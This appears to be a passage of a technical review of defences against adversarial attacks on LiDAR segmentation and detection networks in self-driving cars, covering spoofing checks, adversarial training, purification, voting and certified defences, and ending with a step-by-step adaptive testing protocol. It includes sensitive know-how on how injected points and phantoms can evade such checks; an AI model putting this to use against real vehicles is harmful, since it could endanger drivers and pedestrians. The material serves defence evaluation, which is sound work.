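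CARLO also needs a bounding box. For a segmentation network, a tester could group the points labelled as car, fit a box around each group and compute the same ratios. This might catch a phantom car, but it would not help when added points make the network label a parked car as road, because there would be no car points to group.

### SVF and the segmentation network inside it

Sun and colleagues' second defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), builds information about occlusion into the detector. In a range image, a phantom's points are scattered among returns from the background, so a network may be able to detect that they do not form a solid surface. Two earlier designs that combined a range image with a 3D view were as easy to fool as an ordinary detector, because their outputs depended mostly on the 3D features.

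SVF therefore processes the range image first. A segmentation network estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle, and a 3D detector then receives the points with these probabilities attached. SVF reduced the mean attack success rate to 2.3%, but it also reduced precision on moderately difficult cars, from 76.9% to 74.1% for PointPillars and from 78.6% to 76.6% for PointRCNN.

The tests of SVF directly measured how a segmentation network responds to added points. The network assigned an average vehicle probability below 0.08 to Adv-LiDAR patterns that had fooled Apollo, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. An adaptive attack then tried to raise that average directly, but no pattern reached 0.2.

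This attack, too, could change only a pattern's rotation and distance. The scores also cover only the added points, and Sun and colleagues did not measure the labels of the original points. A network can correctly avoid labelling the added points as a vehicle but still mislabel the road around them. A tester could run the same patterns through SVF's segmentation network and count how many original points change label.

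### Traces of an attack inside the sensor

Laser spoofing leaves traces in the sensor's raw signal that do not appear in the point cloud. For each ray, the sensor records a waveform of the incoming light's strength over time, then keeps a peak and discards the rest. Many modern sensors also use several receivers at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the sensor, so all the receivers record the same false pulses, whereas genuine echoes differ between receivers.

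In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find and delete false pulses before the sensor picks a peak. They tested it on jamming, which floods the sensor with pulses and turns the point cloud into noise. With a real LiDAR, the method reconstructed 92% of the hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73% while driving.

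To create a phantom object, an attacker sends carefully timed pulses instead of a flood. These should also look alike on receivers that record at the same time, but Yoshida and colleagues did not test that case. The method needs waveforms, which standard driving datasets do not include, so a tester using SemanticKITTI would have to simulate them.

### Why physical checks accept a real object

None of these checks can reject a cardboard board on a stand, because its points are real LiDAR returns. In Zhu and colleagues' object attack, the sensor measured the scene correctly, but the network assigned the wrong labels.

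Deleting the board's points would also be unsafe, since the board is a real obstacle. A defence against such objects has to leave their points in the scan and keep the labels of the surrounding points correct.

### Comparing successive scans

A phantom often appears suddenly, whereas a real car travelling at 30 metres per second moves only 3 metres between scans a tenth of a second apart. If a car appears 6 metres ahead where the previous scan showed open road in every direction, the detection is suspect.

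*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) presents a check of this type, called 3D-TC2, for object detectors. It assumes an attacker who can add up to 200 points, tries to create a false object 5 to 8 metres ahead, and knows the internals of both the detector and the check. *ADoPT* (2023) compares point clouds instead of detected objects, which suits segmentation better because it does not depend on bounding boxes. It reports fewer false alarms and more detected attacks than earlier methods, but so far it covers only false objects injected into a single scan.

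The paper suggests extending ADoPT to longer attacks by deleting the spoofed points from each scan, so that the next comparison starts from clean data. This depends on catching the phantom in the first scan. If the check misses it, its points become part of the history that makes the second scan look normal.

An attacker can also avoid a sudden appearance by fixing the phantom to the road, as in some of the ATLAS tests, and having it first appear far away, where scans are sparse and real cars often come into view. A consistency check then gives much less evidence of an attack. Real objects beside the road are consistent across scans from the start.

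For segmentation, a tester could compare labels as well as positions. After correcting for the car's own movement, the software would raise an alarm if points on a parked vehicle changed from "vehicle" to "road" between scans. This would catch an attack that works only intermittently, but it would probably have missed the attack during most of Zhu and colleagues' straight drive, because a label that is wrong from the beginning never changes.

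### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows the network attacked scans with their correct labels, so that it learns to keep those labels. For added points, the aim is

min over w of the average over scans of [max over Z of L(w, P ∪ Z)]

where w stands for the network's weights and Z for any set of added points within the budget and the sensor's limits. The inner maximum is the attack. With a 40-step attack, each training step costs about 41 times as much as usual, and if the attack gets stuck in poor positions, the network learns to resist only those positions. The loss should cover the original points only, for the same reason as in an attack.

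Sun and colleagues tried a simpler version on detectors. They generated 100 patterns of 60 points and inserted two into every training scan. Their attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, but precision on the real cars that are hardest to detect dropped by more than 10%. A partly hidden car also returns few points, so a detector that learns to ignore sparse phantoms can miss that car too.

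In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions*, Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues (2023) developed a method for both segmentation and detection. They first learn a grid of small displacements that makes a fixed network mislabel objects of one class. They then train a new network, using these displacements to deform one randomly chosen object in each scan.

Every point may move only along its own ray, which keeps the deformed scan consistent with the sensor. If u is the ray's direction and v the learned displacement, the point moves by

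r = (v · u) u

For a point straight ahead of the sensor, the method turns a displacement of 10 centimetres forwards and 20 centimetres sideways into a shift of 10 centimetres along the ray. It then averages the shifts from nearby grid positions, giving closer ones more weight, so that neighbouring points move together and the surface stays smooth. It also varies the intensity within a limit.

One of the two losses for segmentation covers the whole scan, so moving some points can also change the labels predicted for points that do not move, as adding points does. But Lehner and colleagues add no points, and they aim to help networks recognise damaged or unusual cars in other datasets, where they report substantial improvements. To adapt the method, a designer could let the attack add points along rays that returned no point during training, then test the network against point layouts found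 by a different search.

### Objects pasted into training scans

Some common training methods may make added points more effective. Many detectors train on scans with stored objects pasted in, a technique called ground-truth sampling. This gives the network more examples of cars and pedestrians, but a pasted car may stand in front of road points that a real car would have hidden. A point-injection attack produces much the same kind of scan, except that in training the pasted object is labelled "car".

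Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness they found in ATLAS, where better detectors were easier to fool with phantoms, to this technique. Their evidence is indirect and comes from adding a module called Latent Occupancy Tracking to the detector PHiM. The module predicts which parts of the scene should contain objects and removes unlikely voxels before detection. In this experiment it based its predictions on neighbouring sectors of the same scan, so errors carried over from earlier scans could not explain the result.

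The module raised precision on clean data from 49.0 to 54.3 and helped slightly against removal attacks. Their success rate fell from 86.8% to 82.3% in the 60° test but stayed at 99.9% in the 20° test. The module made the network more vulnerable to added points in five of the six tests. The average success rate of these attacks rose from 19.8% to 22.2%, an increase of 2.4 percentage points, which the paper rounds up to about 3.

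Zhang and colleagues conclude that pasting has trained the detector to accept inserted objects. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the pasting. The module also improved PHiM's detection in general, and that alone could make it more likely to report a well-formed phantom. Training the same detector with and without pasted objects would be a more direct test.

The question matters for segmentation because some methods for training segmentation networks also paste objects into scans. A tester could train one network on ordinary scans, a second on scans with pasted objects where the points behind each object remain, and a third on scans where the software deletes those points, as Real3D-Aug does. If occlusion errors are the cause, the second network should be the easiest to fool.

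### Purifying the range image

A purifier tries to restore a normal-looking input before the network labels it. The network stays the same, so there is no need to retrain it. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* introduces a small purifier for range images called DU-AP. Given an attacked image Yₙ, it looks for a cleaned image Yᵣ that minimises

½‖Yₙ − Yᵣ‖² + λR(Yᵣ) + μ‖∇ₕYᵣ‖²

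The first term keeps the result close to the received image. The second is a learned measure of how much the result differs from a normal range image, and the third penalises abrupt changes between horizontal neighbours. The method alternates five times between a step that follows the received image and a small network that removes noise. The method has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in LENet, the segmentation network it protects.

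The table shows IoU on SemanticPOSS when the attack may change each distance by up to 6 units. The last row shows results for a version of the network retrained on attacked scans, using Zhou and colleagues' method.

| | All classes | Car | Pole | Trash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.361 | 0.422 |
| Attack | 0.365 | 0.417 | 0.255 | 0.016 |
| Attack, then purification | 0.460 | 0.547 | 0.316 | 0.304 |
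| Attack on the retrained network | 0.431 | 0.671 | 0.298 | 0.122 |

Purification recovered 0.095 of the 0.162 lost to the attack, or 59%. At the other two strengths it recovered 57% and 58%, slightly less than the "over 60%" the paper states for every strength. On SemanticKITTI it recovered between 69% and 74%. For cars, purification recovered only 35% of the loss, well below its average, while retraining recovered 69%.

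The researchers also ran the purifier on a vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR. They had no true labels, so they used the network's output on clean scans as the reference, which makes the clean score 1 by definition. At the middle strength, the attack reduced IoU to 0.361 and purification raised it to 0.437, recovering only 12% of the loss. The purifier therefore did much worse with an unfamiliar sensor and network outputs as labels than it did on the benchmarks.

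These tests only altered existing distances within a limit, while an added point can change one pixel by many metres. For example, an added point at 12 metres might replace a wall at 30 metres in one pixel. If the neighbouring pixels stay fixed at 30 metres and μ is 0.25, the first and third terms together are smallest at 21 metres, so they would move the point only halfway back to the wall. The learned term might bring it closer, but that would need to be tested. A thin pole in front of a wall also produces a few pixels with abruptly smaller distances, so a purifier that removed every such pixel would remove real obstacles.

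The published attack is also designed without knowledge of the purifier. DU-AP is a neural network, so an attacker who knows it can compute gradients through the purifier and LENet together, but the paper reports no such attack. It also gives no score for clean scans that pass through the purifier, although nearly all the scans a car processes would be clean. Bouras and colleagues' diffusion attack, which has no per-pixel limit, would be a further test.

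### Voting across networks

Zhu and colleagues suggest running several segmentation networks and taking the majority label for each point, because they expect attacks to transfer poorly between networks. Voting could also help against attacks that use real objects, because it does not depend on the added points looking physically implausible.

The value of majority voting depends on how often the networks make the same mistake. Suppose the same added points make each of three networks give a target point the attacker's label with a probability of 30%. The majority is then wrong in 21.6% of cases if the errors are independent, and in 30% if they always coincide. If each network fails 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 78.4% of cases, which is worse than using a single network.

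An attacker who knows that the networks vote can optimise the added points against all of them at once. A fair test has to include that attack and compare the vote with the best single network as well as with the average one.

### PointCert's guarantee

The evidence for all the defences so far depends on which attacks researchers tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presents one for networks that give a single label to a whole point cloud.

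PointCert splits the point cloud into m groups. It writes each point's coordinates as text and hashes the text to get a seemingly random but repeatable number. The remainder after dividing this number by m determines the point's group. The network classifies each non-empty group separately, and PointCert chooses the label with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed order of the labels.

Each added point enters one group and can change at most one vote. In the worst case, it takes a vote from the leading label and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading label has M₁ votes and the runner-up M₂, the result cannot change as long as the number of added points is at most

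t = ⌊(M₁ − M₂ − b) / 2⌋

where b is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would not. The brackets mean rounding down.

If a label leads by 230 votes to 120 and ties go to the runner-up, the label is guaranteed to hold for up to 54 added points. Changing 54 votes makes the count 176 to 174, and changing one more makes it 175 to 175. If ties go to the leading label, the guarantee covers 55 points. The guarantee holds wherever the points are, even if the attacker knows the hash function and picks the group for each one. A moved point can affect two groups, the one it leaves and the one it joins, so the guarantee covers about half as many moved points.

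Dividing each 10,000-point ModelNet40 object into 400 groups gave a certified accuracy of 79% for attacks that add, delete or change up to 50 points. Certified accuracy is the share of objects whose label is correct and cannot be altered by any such attack. The network did best when trained on similar small groups, since a group of about 25 points looks very different from a complete object.

### Why one label per cloud is easier to protect

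In PointCert, all 400 groups vote on the label of the whole point cloud. Segmentation gives each original point its own label, and each of these points belongs to only one group. If the network labels each group separately, a target point gets only one vote, and a single added point in its group may be enough to change that vote.

A designer could let the other groups vote too, for example by having each one predict a label for the target point's position. An added point would again change at most one vote per target point, so the same formula would apply to each label. But the votes would be poor, because a car with 100 points would average one point per four groups, and most groups would have to label it without any of its points.

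The number of groups also limits the guarantee, which could cover no more than 200 added points even if all 400 groups agreed. Covering 1,000 would take at least 2,000 groups, each with about 60 points from a scan of 120,000. PointCert took up to half a second to classify an object of 10,000 points, whereas a LiDAR produces a whole scan every tenth of a second.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, do certify a label per point, but against moved points. Their method adds random noise to the whole input many times and counts the labels each point receives. It returns a label only if there is strong evidence that its probability under noise exceeds a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. The guarantee then covers any displacement with a total size of at most

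R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.17, on a scale where the object's farthest point is 1 from its centre. This limit covers the displacements of all the points together. If all 2,048 points of an object moved equally far, each could move by less than 0.004.

Abstaining is necessary because a single unstable point, such as one on the boundary between two parts, would otherwise invalidate the guarantee for the whole cloud. Each label also needs its own statistical test, and the risks of error add up. If each of 120,000 labels had a 0.1% risk of a false guarantee, a scan could contain 120 false guarantees on average. To keep the risk at 0.1% for the whole scan, the simplest correction divides the risk allowed per label by 120,000. With τ = 0.75, a point whose label never changed would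 then need 65 noisy runs instead of 25, and less stable points would need many more.

A network trained with noise labelled 81% of the points on ShapeNet objects with the correct part, such as the leg or seat of a chair. With certification, 62% of the points had a correct and guaranteed label, and the method abstained on 32%. The time per object rose from 0.6 to 54 seconds. Fischer and colleagues' proof compares inputs with the same number of points, so it does not cover attacks that add points.

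### Running an adaptive test

A defence can appear to work because the attack was designed for an undefended network. Adaptive attacks are designed to beat a particular defence, and Zhang, Jia and colleagues cite some that succeeded every time against defences for single-object classifiers. A tester could use the following steps to check a segmentation network's defence against added points.

1. **Fix the attacker's limits and the target points.** State the point budget, the sector and the ray rules before running anything, along with what the attacker knows about the defence. Use the same limits with and without the defence.

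2. **Attack the undefended network.** If this attack is weak, a good result for the defence means little. Then run the same added points through the defended network. The difference shows how well the defence handles an attacker who is unaware of it.

3. **Include the defence in the attack.** For a purifier, compute the gradient through the purifier and the network together. For a check that raises an alarm, minimise L + λC, where L is the attacker's loss on the target points and C measures how suspicious the scan looks to the check. Try several values of λ. If the defence makes random choices, average the gradient over several of them.

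4. **Let the attack use all its freedom.** The attacks on CARLO and SVF could only rotate a pattern and change its distance. A stronger attack would also choose the ray and distance of every point, start from many layouts, and look for places where the defence has little evidence, such as in front of surfaces that return few echoes.

5. **Add an attack without gradients.** Rounding, hashing and yes-or-no alarms can make gradients useless without making the network safer. A genetic search works in such cases, and so does the Square Attack from *LiDAR-SHIELD* if the tester restricts it to adding points. If either one beats the gradient attack, the gradient attack needs more work.

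6. **Count an attack as successful only if it changes the labels and escapes the check.** Suppose the old attack changes the target labels in 150 of 200 scenes and the check catches 120 of those, so 30 attacks succeed. An adaptive attack may change the labels in only 100 scenes, but if the check catches 20, then 80 succeed.

7. **Raise the budget until the defence fails.** Plot the success rate against the number of added points. With a very large budget almost any defence should fail, and if the success rate stays near zero, the attack probably has a fault.

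8. **Measure the cost on clean scans.** Report the IoU of each class, the processing time, and how many genuine points the defence deletes. At ten scans per second, a false alarm in one scan out of 1,000 means 36 false alarms an hour.

9. **Repeat the final attack on new drives.** Choose the defence's thresholds and the attack's settings on one set of drives and score them on another. For each budget, report the most successful attack, including any that the tester first ran on the undefended network.
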